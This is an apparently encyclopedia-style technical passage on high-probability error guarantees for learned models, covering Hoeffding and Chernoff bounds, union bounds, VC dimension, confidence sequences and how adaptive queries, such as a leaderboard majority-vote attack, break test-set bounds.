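# High-probability error guarantees for learned models under adversarial and repeated queries

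## What a high-probability error guarantee says

A high-probability error guarantee is a mathematical statement that the error of a learned model, or an estimate of that error, stays within a stated tolerance except with a small stated probability. A learned model is any rule that a computer has fitted to examples, such as a spam classifier, a language model, or a filter that guesses whether an item is in a database. Nobody can test a model on every input it will receive, so people test it on a sample and infer how it will perform on the rest. The guarantee quantifies how reliable that inference is.

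Herman Chernoff published the first of the standard bounds in 1952, though he credited it to Herman Rubin, according to *A Simple and Combinatorial Approach to Proving Chernoff Bounds and Their Generalizations* (Kuszmaul, 2025). Wassily Hoeffding published his version in 1963, and in 1984 Leslie Valiant built a theory of machine learning on guarantees of this form. The classical bounds rest on assumptions about how inputs are chosen and how the data is queried. Guarantees are therefore harder to obtain when someone picks inputs to make the model fail or queries the same data repeatedly.

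### Two errors and two numbers

The population error of a classifier f is the probability that f is wrong on a fresh input drawn from a distribution of inputs and their true labels. Its empirical error is the fraction of a given sample on which f is wrong, and it serves as an estimate of the population error. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares the population error to the average height of a large population, which is the quantity of interest but cannot be observed without measuring everyone.

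A population error is defined for a particular distribution of inputs and can change when that distribution does. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) bounds this change for detectors of machine-written text. If a fixed detector raises false alarms at rate q on one distribution of human documents, and a second distribution differs from the first by at most d in the probability it gives to any event, then the false-alarm rate on the second is at most q + d. Using this bound requires knowing d, which cannot be learned from a small sample from the new setting without further assumptions about the documents.

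The guarantee has two parameters. The tolerance α is the largest allowed gap between the estimate and the truth, and the failure probability δ is the probability that the gap exceeds α.

The guarantee needs both the tolerance α and the failure probability δ. Without δ, it would have to hold for every possible sample, including very unrepresentative ones. For example, a classifier with a 10% population error has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of making no mistakes on 100 random examples. Without α, the empirical error would have to equal the population error exactly, which almost never happens. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) makes the same point about intervals for a program's failure rate. It is easy to give an interval that always contains the true rate, such as 0 to 1, or a very narrow one, such as a single point, but hard to give one that is both narrow and right.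 Valiant's learning model uses the same two parameters, which is why the field calls it "probably approximately correct" learning.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Fix f first and draw the sample afterwards. Each example is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability equal to the population error, and the empirical error is the average of n independent outcomes, each 0 or 1. For such an average, Hoeffding's inequality gives

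P(gap ≥ α) ≤ 2 exp(−2nα²),

where the gap is the absolute difference between the empirical and the population error. The factor 2 covers the two directions in which the estimate can miss. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* has the general form, for independent variables with any bounded ranges. Nothing in it depends on how f works or how large f is.

The exponential comes from a short argument. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a non-negative random quantity reaches a level c by its expected value divided by c. Applied to the number of errors directly, this gives very little. The trick, which Mulzer (2018), in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, traces to Sergei Bernstein, is to apply it to an exponential of that number. Write S for the number of errors in the sample, p for the population error and λ for any positive number. Then

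P(S − np ≥ nα) ≤ E[exp(λ(S − np))] / exp(λnα).

Because the examples are independent, the expectation splits into a product of n factors, one for each example. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma, which applies to variables between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnα). This bound is smallest at λ = 4α, where it equals exp(−2nα²). The same argument bounds the probability of a deviation in the other direction.

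Setting the bound equal to δ and solving for α gives

α = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With n = 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, α is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A classifier that gets 8% of these examples wrong has a population error between roughly 6.6% and 9.4%, at 95% confidence. Many popular benchmarks have test sets of about this size, and Dive into Deep Learning notes that thousands of papers a year report improvements of one point or less.

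The number of examples a tester needs grows much faster as α shrinks than as δ shrinks. Halving α requires four times as many examples. At a tolerance of one percentage point, cutting δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the requirement only from about 18,400 examples to about 72,500. (The textbook chapter gives 15,000 for one point at 95% confidence because it counts misses in one direction only.) Much of what people do with these bounds relies on this difference.

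The derivation assumes three conditions, each easy to violate without noticing. One is that f was chosen before the sample was drawn. The proof of the test-set bound in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) begins by fixing the classifier, since only then are its errors on the held-out examples independent draws. A model that has memorised its training labels has zero empirical error on that data, whatever its population error. Another condition is that the sample size is fixed in advance. As Ray and Thakkar note, Hoeffding's bound does not apply when a tester looks at the results as they arrive and uses them to decide when to stop.

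The remaining condition is that the examples are independent, though this can be relaxed slightly. Mulzer shows that the same kind of bound holds when the tester draws without replacement from a finite pool, and also under a form of negative correlation between the outcomes. Positive correlation can invalidate the bound. For example, ten thousand light rewrites of the same ten documents provide much less evidence than ten thousand independent examples.

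### A sharper bound for rare errors

Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of the size of the error rate. It has to hold for a classifier that is wrong half the time, where the estimate fluctuates most, so it is wasteful for one that is wrong one time in a hundred. The multiplicative Chernoff bound measures the deviation as a proportion of the expected number of errors, μ = np. In the form that Mulzer derives, with r for the relative deviation,

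P(S ≤ (1 − r)μ) ≤ exp(−r²μ/2) for r between 0 and 1,

P(S ≥ (1 + r)μ) ≤ exp(−min(r², r)μ/4) for any r ≥ 0.

The first line matters more for safety because it limits the chance that a bad model looks good. Suppose the population error is 1% and n is 10,000, so that the sample should contain about 100 errors. One-sided Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of 50 or fewer errors by about 61%, which is too weak to be useful. The Chernoff bound gives less than 4 in a million.

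Kuszmaul advises remembering that n and p are "red herrings" and only μ matters. The count of errors typically strays from μ by something like √μ, so a tester needs enough expected errors. By the Chernoff bound, about 24,000 examples are enough to be 95% sure that a model with an error rate of 0.1% will show at least half that rate in testing. Hoeffding's inequality would require about six million. The required sample grows like 1/p with the Chernoff bound and like 1/p² with Hoeffding's inequality.

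### The union bound

Most testers have more than one model, and the union bound covers this case. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent.

A coin puzzle in lecture slides from Georgia Tech shows why something of the kind is necessary. A fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads every time with probability 1/1,024. If 1,000 fair coins are each tossed ten times, the chance that at least one comes up heads every time is about 62%. (The union bound gives 1,000/1,024, or about 98%, which is correct but loose.) That coin is no different from the others, and in the same way, one of 1,000 mediocre classifiers may do well on a test set by luck.

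For k models, the bad events are the k gaps that reach α. Adding up Hoeffding's bound over all of them gives

P(some gap ≥ α) ≤ 2k exp(−2nα²), so α = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 as before, 1,000 models fixed in advance simultaneously have gaps of at most about 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for a single model. For a million models, the bound is about 3.0. The bound grows slowly because the failure probability falls exponentially with the square of the allowed gap. Widening the gap from 1.4 to 2.3 points is enough to cut each model's failure probability from 0.05 to 0.00005, so the total across 1,000 models stays at 0.05. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, summarises the growth as of order √(log k / n). For a class of infinitely many models, summing the failure probabilities gives no useful bound, and some measure of how flexible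 the class is must replace k.

The union bound is even looser when the bad events overlap. If two classifiers err on the same inputs, a test set that makes one look better or worse than it is will do the same for the other, but the union bound still adds both failure probabilities in full. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models in practice agree far more than their accuracies alone would imply, and derives much tighter bounds for similar models.

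### When the test finds no failures

Sometimes the sample contains no errors at all. The empirical error is then zero, and it would be a mistake to take the population error for zero as well. An exact answer is available, with no inequality from the Hoeffding family. If the true failure rate is U, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − U)ⁿ. Find the value of U at which this probability has dropped to δ:

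(1 − U)ⁿ = δ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If the true error rate were above U, a test with no failures would have probability less than δ. U is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound (1934) for zero failures. The general method sets the bound in the same way for any number of observed failures, using the exact binomial probability of seeing that many or fewer. A single failure raises the 95% limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

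The bound 3/n is called the "rule of three". It holds because U is close to ln(1/δ)/n for large n, and at δ = 0.05 the numerator is ln 20, or 2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality gives only 1.2%. Mandap and colleagues calculate that an auditor needs 2,995 trials without a failure to show a rate below one in a thousand.

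The 95% is a property of the procedure over many audits of the same fixed size. It is not the probability that this model's failure rate lies below U, and it does not mean that the next batch will also be clean. A clean test does not show that failures are possible at all. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to sampled language model outputs and has this limitation, because the lower bound on the harm rate is zero when the sample contains no harmful output.

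### Who asks, and what they have seen

So far, the data has been used only to estimate how often a model is wrong. Statistical queries generalise this. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) defines a query as a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each labelled example, together with a tolerance α. Any answer within α of the function's population average is acceptable. A model's population error is the average of the function that equals 1 where the model is wrong and 0 elsewhere. Later work allows functions with any values between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality also applies to these.

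Kearns's definition contains no failure probability δ because it requires every answer to be within tolerance. A failure probability is needed again when the answers are estimated from a real sample, since the sample can be unrepresentative.

"Query" also commonly means an input that someone submits to a model, or an item that someone looks up in a filter. Under both meanings, which bounds apply depends on how the queries were chosen. Theorists describe the worst case as an adversary. A non-adaptive (or oblivious) adversary fixes all the queries before seeing any answer, while an adaptive adversary chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. Neither has to be hostile. For example, a researcher who adjusts a model after each look at its test score counts as adaptive.

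The union bound above covers any non-adaptive adversary, however malicious. The adversary can choose the 1,000 worst models imaginable, and the 2.3-point bound still holds as long as the list is complete before the sample is drawn. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) observe in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* that statistical theory usually assumes this order, while in practice analysts' questions often depend on earlier results from the same dataset. If the adversary is adaptive, the derivation fails at its first step, because the model may depend on the sample.

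Besides past answers, the adversary may have seen the model's parameters, the training data or the random numbers behind a defence. This access matters because guarantees differ in what they treat as random. Hoeffding's inequality treats the sample as random and the model as fixed. For an algorithm that adds noise to its answers, the probability may be over the algorithm's own random choices, with the data held fixed. Other constructions draw a secret key once at the start, and the probability is only over the choice of key, which is no longer random to an adversary who learns it.

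An average over the wrong thing can hide a high error rate, as a small example from Mandap and colleagues shows. A threshold H is drawn at random between 0 and 1, then a score X is drawn in the same way, and an alarm is raised if X exceeds H. Over both draws, the probability of a false alarm is exactly one half. But the threshold is drawn only once and then stays in use, so a user who gets H = 0.1 has a false-alarm rate of 90% from then on, even though the guarantee of one half is still true.

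A guarantee that covers every query at once is much stronger than one that covers a single query. A model with a population error of 0.1% has a 99.9% chance of being right on a random input, but over 10,000 random inputs it will make about ten mistakes on average, and the chance that it makes none is about 1 in 22,000. For k queries, the union bound shows that all the answers are likely to be right only if the failure probability for each query is small compared with 1/k. These figures don't apply to inputs that someone has chosen. If the model is wrong on one input in a thousand and an adversary knows which, the adversary can submit only those inputs and make the model wrong every time, even though its population error is still 0.1%.

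## Bounding many errors at once

The union bound for 1,000 models requires the list of models to be fixed before the sample is drawn, but a training algorithm uses the sample to choose the model that fits it best. Sutherland (2025) therefore warns, in the lecture notes *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, against applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the trained model.

### The model that training picks

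The way round this is to list every model that training could possibly return. Call this class H, and write |H| for its size. As long as H does not depend on the sample, the union bound applies with |H| in place of k. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H then has a gap below α once

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2α²).

If every model in H has empirical error within α of its population error, then so does the trained model, because it belongs to H, however the algorithm chose it. Even an adversary who reads the whole sample and picks the model in H with the most misleading empirical error gets a gap of at most α between the two errors.

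When the same event holds, an algorithm that returns the model with the lowest empirical error comes within 2α of the lowest population error in H. The returned model's population error is at most α above its empirical error. Its empirical error is no higher than that of the model with the lowest population error, which is at most α above that model's population error.

The formula requires about 87,500 examples for a million candidate models at a tolerance of one percentage point and δ = 0.05, compared with 18,400 for a single model. The required sample size depends on the logarithm of |H|, so squaring the number of candidates less than doubles it.

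Every model on a real computer belongs to a finite class, since b bits of memory can hold at most 2^b different models. For large networks, though, the resulting guarantee needs too many examples to be useful. Sutherland considers a 100-megabyte image classifier, which is small by current standards. Its 800 million bits give ln|H| ≈ 555 million, and guaranteeing with probability one half that training comes within 20 percentage points of the best such network would take about 28 billion examples.

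The union bound doesn't require equal shares of δ, however. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use unequal ones for the task of recovering a computer program from examples of its inputs and outputs. A language model assigns each candidate program f a probability p(f), and f then gets the share δ·p(f). A program with error rate e agrees with the target on n random inputs with probability at most (1 − e)ⁿ ≤ exp(−en). Setting this equal to δ·p(f) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every program that makes no mistakes on the sample has a population error of at most

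(ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a program with p(f) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, 10,000 test inputs and δ = 0.05, the error bound is 0.72%. The formula doesn't include the number of possible programs, which is infinite. The probabilities must not depend on the test inputs, but they need not be accurate. If the language model assigns the right program a very low probability, the bound still holds but is weaker.

### Infinite classes

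Weights help when the candidates can be listed. Linear classifiers have real-valued coefficients, so there are too many classifiers to list, and most differ from their neighbours too slightly for any sample to distinguish them. The bound instead depends on how many different ways the class can label a given set of points.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who developed this theory from the 1960s onwards, applied the union bound to infinite classes by comparing two samples. If some classifier has a large gap between its empirical error on a sample of n points and its population error, it will probably also have a large gap between its errors on that sample and on a second, imaginary sample of n points. The gap between the two sample errors depends only on how the classifier labels the 2n points, and even an infinite class can label them in at most 2^(2n) ways. The union bound can then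 be taken over labellings instead of classifiers.

A count of 2^(2n) would still be too large, because its logarithm grows as fast as the sample. The VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way, determines when the count is smaller. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, gives these examples:

- Thresholds on a line have d = 1. They can label one point either way, but of two points they can never mark only the left one as positive.
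- Discs in the plane have d = 3.
- Linear classifiers with D features and an offset have d = D + 1.

For a class of VC dimension d, the number of possible labellings can double with each new point, up to d points. For n points beyond that, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of labellings to the number of subsets of those points with at most d members, which is at most (en/d)^d, where e ≈ 2.718. Thresholds produce only n + 1 labellings of n points. Linear classifiers with ten features produce at most about 10³⁷ labellings of 10,000 points, out of more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible ones.

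So d(ln(n/d) + 1) takes the place of ln|H|. In Sutherland's version, the model with the lowest empirical error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, worse than the best in the class by at most

√((2d/n)(ln(n/d) + 1)) + √((2/n) ln(2/δ)).

For the ten-feature linear classifiers, the limit is 15.8 points with 10,000 examples and 1.9 points with a million. The formula holds for any distribution of inputs, which is partly why the limit is so loose. The formula gives no useful limit for a neural network whose VC dimension exceeds the number of training examples.

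### When models make the same mistakes

Counting labellings removes exact duplicates, but the union bound still counts near-duplicates in full. Sutherland gives the example of two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one parameter.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Horia Mania and colleagues measured the overlap between 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. They counted two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. The average pair agreed on 85% of images. Models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have agreed on 62%.

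Agreement between models helps because it correlates the gaps between their empirical and population errors. If one model's gap is small, a second model that agrees with it on most images can have a large gap only if the few images on which they differ are unrepresentative. Each further model therefore adds less than its full failure probability to the total.

Mania and colleagues calculated how many models a tester could evaluate on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still be 95% sure that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the true value. They assumed every model was 75.6% accurate, the average of their 66 models. Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound allows about 550 models. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with exact binomial probabilities raises this to 257,397, and the correction for similarity raises it about fourfold again. Most of the improvement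 in this case therefore came from using exact probabilities.

The fourfold gain also assumes that every pair of models agrees on at least 85% of images, but 85% was only the average. A stronger assumption, that each image is either easy enough for every model to get right or one on which the models err independently, raises the number of testable models to about 100 million. Real models do not quite fit this assumption, since all 66 failed on the same 4.7% of images. The researchers expected this to make the true number even higher, but did not prove it. On the smaller CIFAR-10 benchmark, where models from an automated search agreed on 97.5% of images, the first assumption multiplied the number of testable models by about 10 and the second by about 16,000.

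These calculations need the similarities as an input. Krishnamurthy, Lyubarskaja and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven Error Estimation*, avoid this by using a second dataset. They use the first dataset to compute an estimate for each model, which fixes the unknown estimation errors. They then use the second dataset to compute an upper bound on each error that holds with probability 1 − δ, with no correction for the number of models. With probability 1 − δ, the largest of these bounds is at least as large as the largest error.

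The proof is short. The first dataset determines which model has the largest error. The bound for that model fails with probability at most δ, and the maximum over all models can only be higher. The method doesn't require |H| or a VC dimension, and it works for infinite classes.

The number of models still affects the maximum, but through the data. With 1,000 unrelated models, a few of the bounds will come out high by chance and raise the maximum, whereas the bounds for 1,000 near-copies rise and fall together and the maximum stays low. The drawbacks are that the method needs the second dataset and gives all models a single bound, which may be far too wide for most of them.

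### Fresh data for every check

Sometimes nobody can list the models in advance, because each one depends on how the last one failed. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied a learner that proposes a complete hypothesis and asks a teacher whether it is exactly right. The teacher either says yes or returns a counterexample. Angluin calls this an equivalence query. In one of her examples, the learner must work out when one poker hand beats another. It might propose that the first hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value, and the teacher could answer with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks.

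A human expert can usually judge a single case but not a whole hypothesis, so Angluin replaces the equivalence query with a random test. The learner draws new labelled examples and checks the hypothesis against them. An example that the hypothesis gets wrong serves as the counterexample. If there is none, the learner stops and returns the hypothesis.

The danger is that a bad hypothesis passes by luck. Nobody knows how many tests there will be, so the learner cannot divide δ by their number. Instead, the first test gets a failure budget of δ/2, the second δ/4, and the i-th δ/2^i. However long the series runs, the budgets add up to no more than δ. The sample for the i-th test, in the form that Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025) give in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, is

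qᵢ = (1/α)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

A hypothesis whose population error exceeds α passes the i-th test with probability at most (1 − α)^qᵢ ≤ exp(−αqᵢ) ≤ δ/2^i. By the union bound, the learner returns such a hypothesis with probability at most δ. *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* (2017) divides the failure probability δ in the same way to learn sets of if–then rules.

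The hypotheses in this argument depend heavily on earlier answers, but the argument still works because the i-th sample is drawn only after the learner settles on the i-th hypothesis. Given any history up to that moment, the hypothesis is fixed and the new examples are independent of it, as the basic bound requires. The failure probability is therefore at most δ/2^i after every possible history, so it is at most δ/2^i overall. The union bound then adds these probabilities across the tests, which do not need to be independent of one another. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the hypotheses, provided the adversary cannot see or influence the examples still to come.

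With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test needs 369 fresh examples and the hundredth needs 7,232, for a total of about 380,000 over 100 tests. Budgets that shrink more slowly require fewer examples over a long series of tests. Budgets of δ/(i(i + 1)) for the i-th test also add up to δ but reduce the total to about 103,000. If the learner had known that there would be exactly 100 tests, equal budgets would have required 761 examples per test, or 76,100 in all. If all 100 hypotheses had been chosen before the sample was drawn, a single set of 761 examples would have been enough to test them all.

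Under this method, that hundredfold difference comes from allowing adaptivity. When the dataset size is fixed, adaptivity increases the tolerance instead. If 10,000 examples are divided into 100 batches and each batch is used to estimate one model's error, the tolerance at an overall δ of 0.05 is about 20 percentage points. If the 100 models are chosen in advance, each can be scored on all 10,000 examples, and the tolerance is about 2 points. In general, using each batch only once makes the tolerance √k times larger for k models.

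The guarantee also depends on the distribution of the random examples. Fernando and colleagues study a security problem in which an analyst who can run a program but not read its code tries to infer which inputs it accepts. L*, Angluin's classic algorithm for learning such languages, relies on equivalence queries, which nobody can answer in this setting. The analyst can test random strings instead, but then the guarantee covers only the distribution those strings are drawn from. An attacker looks for the rare malformed input that the program wrongly accepts, and all such inputs together may have a probability far below α.

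True counterexamples would be much more informative than random examples, because a learner with an error rate of α has to draw about 1/α random examples to see one mistake, while a teacher would supply one every time. Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness*, proved that if the teacher draws counterexamples at random from the region where the hypothesis is wrong, the number needed grows only as (d + log(1/δ)) log⁹(1/α), compared with about d/α random examples in the worst case. This is an exponential improvement in principle, but ignoring constants, log⁹(1/α) drops below 1/α only when α is smaller than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

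Chan and Cotterell instead reduce the number of labels needed. Their learner draws one set of unlabelled inputs at the start, then chooses which to show the user based on how well each would separate the remaining candidate programs. These choices depend on earlier answers, but the weighted bound still holds because it covers every program at once. The method's weakness is that the learner stops as soon as one group of equivalent programs holds more than half of the probability, while the error bound applies only if that group is the right one.

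### Looking while the sample grows

A tester with only one model can still decide when to stop based on the results so far. Suppose examples arrive one at a time, and the tester recomputes Hoeffding's 95% interval after each. Each interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true error rate, but the chance that at least one of them misses keeps growing. If the tester never stops, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that some interval will eventually miss with probability 1, for any true error rate strictly between 0 and 1.

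Splitting δ works here too. If the look after t examples is allowed a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)), the intervals all hold with probability at least 1 − δ. At t = 10,000 the tolerance is 3.3 points, compared with 1.4 for a single planned look. Much of that increase is unnecessary. The samples after 10,000 and 10,001 examples are almost the same, so their intervals nearly always fail together, but the union bound still counts both failure probabilities in full.

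A martingale argument avoids the charge. Take the exponential from the proof of Hoeffding's inequality and follow it over time:

M_t = exp(λ(S_t − tp) − tλ²/8),

where S_t is the number of errors in the first t examples and M₀ = 1. Each new example multiplies M by a factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1. This makes M a supermartingale, which is like a martingale except that its expected next value may also be lower than its present one. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, interpret such processes as a gambler's wealth in a game with no advantage for the gambler.

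Ville's inequality (1939) limits the gambler's luck over the whole game:

P(M_t ≥ 1/δ at some time t) ≤ δ.

To see why, let the gambler stop on first reaching 1/δ. No stopping rule can raise the expected wealth above the initial 1, so by Markov's inequality the chance of ever getting there is at most δ. Applying this in both directions, with δ/2 for each, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the gap after t examples is below

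ln(2/δ)/(λt) + λ/8

for every t at once.

The tester must choose λ in advance, and the choice determines when the bound is tightest. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.054, the tolerance at 10,000 examples is 1.4 points, the same as Hoeffding's bound gives for a single planned look, even if the tester has already looked 9,999 times. At 1,000 examples the tolerance is 7.5 points, compared with Hoeffding's 4.3. At 100,000 it is 0.75 points, compared with 0.43, and the tolerance never falls below 0.68 points.

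Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed bounds whose width does go to zero. For outcomes between 0 and 1, one of their formulas gives a tolerance of about

0.85 √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / t),

or 2.1 points at 10,000 examples. The double logarithm grows so slowly that the tester pays little more for looking ten million times than for looking ten thousand times.

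A series of intervals of this kind is called a confidence sequence. According to *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023), covering the truth at all sample sizes at once is equivalent to covering it whenever the tester stops, under any stopping rule that uses only the data so far. The tester may therefore stop early because the result looks good, or extend the test because it looks bad. Ray and Thakkar's tool for certifying a program's failure rate combines confidence sequences with the union bound. It divides the program's inputs into regions during the run and keeps a separate confidence sequence for each region it samples. The number of regions is capped beforehand, so the tool can divide δ among them before their boundaries are set.

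Confidence sequences can also remain valid when the model changes. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives intervals for the running average of each outcome's expected value given the past, without assuming anything about how that expected value changes. A tester could therefore retrain the model after every example, score each version only on the next example, and get a valid bound on the average population error of the versions used so far.

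The argument requires each version to be scored on a new example. It fails if the tester scores a new version on old examples, because those examples may have shaped that version. Given the past data, the version's outcomes on the old examples are already determined, and their average can be far from the population error. A confidence sequence lets the tester use the results so far to decide when to stop, but it does not allow the tester to choose new tests to run on data already seen.

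## Why queries that depend on earlier answers break the bound

Testing a new model on old data is harmless if the tester would have chosen the same model without seeing the earlier results, but it causes problems if those results influenced the choice. On a competition leaderboard, for example, a team submits predictions, sees its score on a set of hidden labels, and uses that score to design its next submission.

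### The step that fails

We call a sample misleading for a model if the model's empirical error on it differs from the model's population error by at least α. By Hoeffding's inequality, a random sample of size n is misleading for any one fixed model with probability at most 2 exp(−2nα²). For n = 10,000 and α = 10 percentage points, this bound is less than 10⁻⁸⁶.

Which samples are misleading depends on the model, so an analyst who already knows something about the sample can pick a model for which it is misleading. Hoeffding's inequality does not limit the probability of this, because its proof assumes that the model's errors on the examples are independent. If the analyst built the model from earlier scores, whether it is wrong on one example depends on the labels of all the others.

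Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give the same explanation for the failure in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Each step of an analysis has a guarantee for any fixed earlier outputs, but the analyst runs the step on outputs that depend on the same data. Their example is Freedman's paradox, which comes from a 1983 simulation. An analyst selects the variables that correlate with an outcome and then fits a regression to them on the same data. The regression shows significant relationships even when none exist.

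### The majority-vote attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that produces a large error from very little information. The version here is slightly different and easier to calculate.

Suppose every true label is a coin flip, 0 or 1, unrelated to the input. Every classifier then has a population error of exactly 50%. The analyst cannot see the n test labels, only the score of each submission, and proceeds as follows:

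1. Submit k classifiers that label every input at random.
2. Reverse all the answers of each classifier that scored below one half.
3. Submit the majority vote of the k resulting classifiers.

The test accuracy of a random classifier has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point for n = 10,000. Reversing a classifier that scored 49.6% gives one that scores 50.4%, so after step 2 no classifier scores below 50%. A normal variable is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. The classifiers therefore have an average test accuracy of about 1/2 + 0.4/√n, or 50.4% for n = 10,000.

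Now take a single test example. Each of the k classifiers is right on it with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n, and their votes are independent. The number of correct votes has mean k/2 + 0.4k/√n and standard deviation of about √k/2. The majority is right if this number exceeds k/2, which is 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations below the mean. Hence

test accuracy of the majority vote ≈ Φ(0.8√(k/n)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With k = 1,000 and n = 10,000, this is Φ(0.25), or 60%. On fresh inputs the majority vote is still right half the time.

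The table compares the attack with the non-adaptive bound for n = 10,000. The last column gives the tolerance that would hold at δ = 0.05 if the analyst had fixed all k + 1 classifiers in advance.

| Random classifiers (k) | Test accuracy of the majority vote | Gap from the truth | Non-adaptive tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.0% | 1.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 53.2% | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |
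| 1,000 | 60.0% | 10.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 78.8% | 28.8 points | 2.5 points |

The first k submissions satisfy the non-adaptive bound because they do not depend on the sample. Only the last one, the vote, violates it. Each score reveals very little about any single label, but the vote adds up k small advantages, while the random parts of the guesses largely cancel.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the low scorers instead of reversing them. This leaves half as many votes and would lower the 60% to about 57%. They tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. The attacker did not need to know which labels these were, and the final submission did much better than chance on them and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

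Rounding the scores does not prevent this unless the rounding is very coarse. Blum and Hardt proved that the gap is still of order √(k/n) when every reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is one percentage point for n = 10,000. The competition platform Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to prevent the gap.

### Counting every possible query

A union bound can still cover the last submission if it includes every classifier that the analyst might have submitted. If the analyst's strategy and random choices are fixed, the last submission depends only on the earlier answers, so there are at most as many possible last submissions as possible sequences of those answers.

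The majority-vote attack uses only one fact about each score, whether it is below one half. That makes 2^k possible sequences, and putting 2^k in place of k in the usual formula gives

α = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

For k = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the tolerance is 18.7 points. The bound is valid and within a factor of two of the 10 points that the attack achieves. But the tolerance reaches 50 points at about 7,200 queries, where even a perfect test score would not show that a classifier is better than guessing. An analyst who uses the exact scores has far more possible last submissions, because each score can take 10,001 values. After 1,000 such scores, the tolerance is 68 points, so the bound is vacuous.

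Dwork and colleagues state more generally that if the earlier outputs fit into b bits, adaptivity multiplies the failure probability by at most 2^b. An evaluator can therefore keep the bound useful by revealing less. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies this to AI agents that modify themselves and check each change against the same benchmark. The agent learns only whether the evaluator accepted the change, and the evaluator divides the failure probability among all possible sequences of decisions.

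### Two rounds are enough

*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) measures adaptivity in rounds. An analysis has r rounds if its queries divide into r batches and no query depends on the answers to others in its own batch. Non-adaptive queries take one round, and k queries that each depend on the answer to the one before take k rounds. The majority-vote attack takes two rounds, because the analyst can submit all the random classifiers in the first.

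With one round, the largest error over k queries is of order √(log k / n). With two or more rounds, it can be of order √(k/n). Both rates are tight up to constant factors, so nearly all the increase in worst-case error comes with the second round. At a fixed tolerance, squaring the number of queries doubles the data needed with one round and roughly squares it with two or more. In the worst case, reusing one dataset and reporting exact scores is hardly better than splitting the data into k batches and using a fresh batch for each query.

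If the analyst knows there will be only two rounds, keeping half of the data for the second round solves the problem with little loss of precision. In the example above, the analyst would score the majority vote on 5,000 unused labels, and the score would be within 1.9 points of 50% at 95% confidence.

Even the √(k/n) rate requires rounded answers when queries can take any value between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues note that with infinite precision, two queries can be enough for an unbounded error, because the first answer can encode the whole dataset. For example, number the possible data points 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose the first query assigns the value (n + 1)^(−j) to point j. Multiplying the exact average by n and writing the result in base n + 1 gives a number whose j-th fractional digit is the number of times point j occurs in the sample. The second query then assigns 1 to every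 point in the sample and 0 to all others, so its empirical average is 1, while its population average can be close to 0. Rounding limits how much each answer can reveal about the sample. A classifier's error on n examples can take only n + 1 values, so it needs no further rounding to prevent this particular attack.

### More classes, slower attacks

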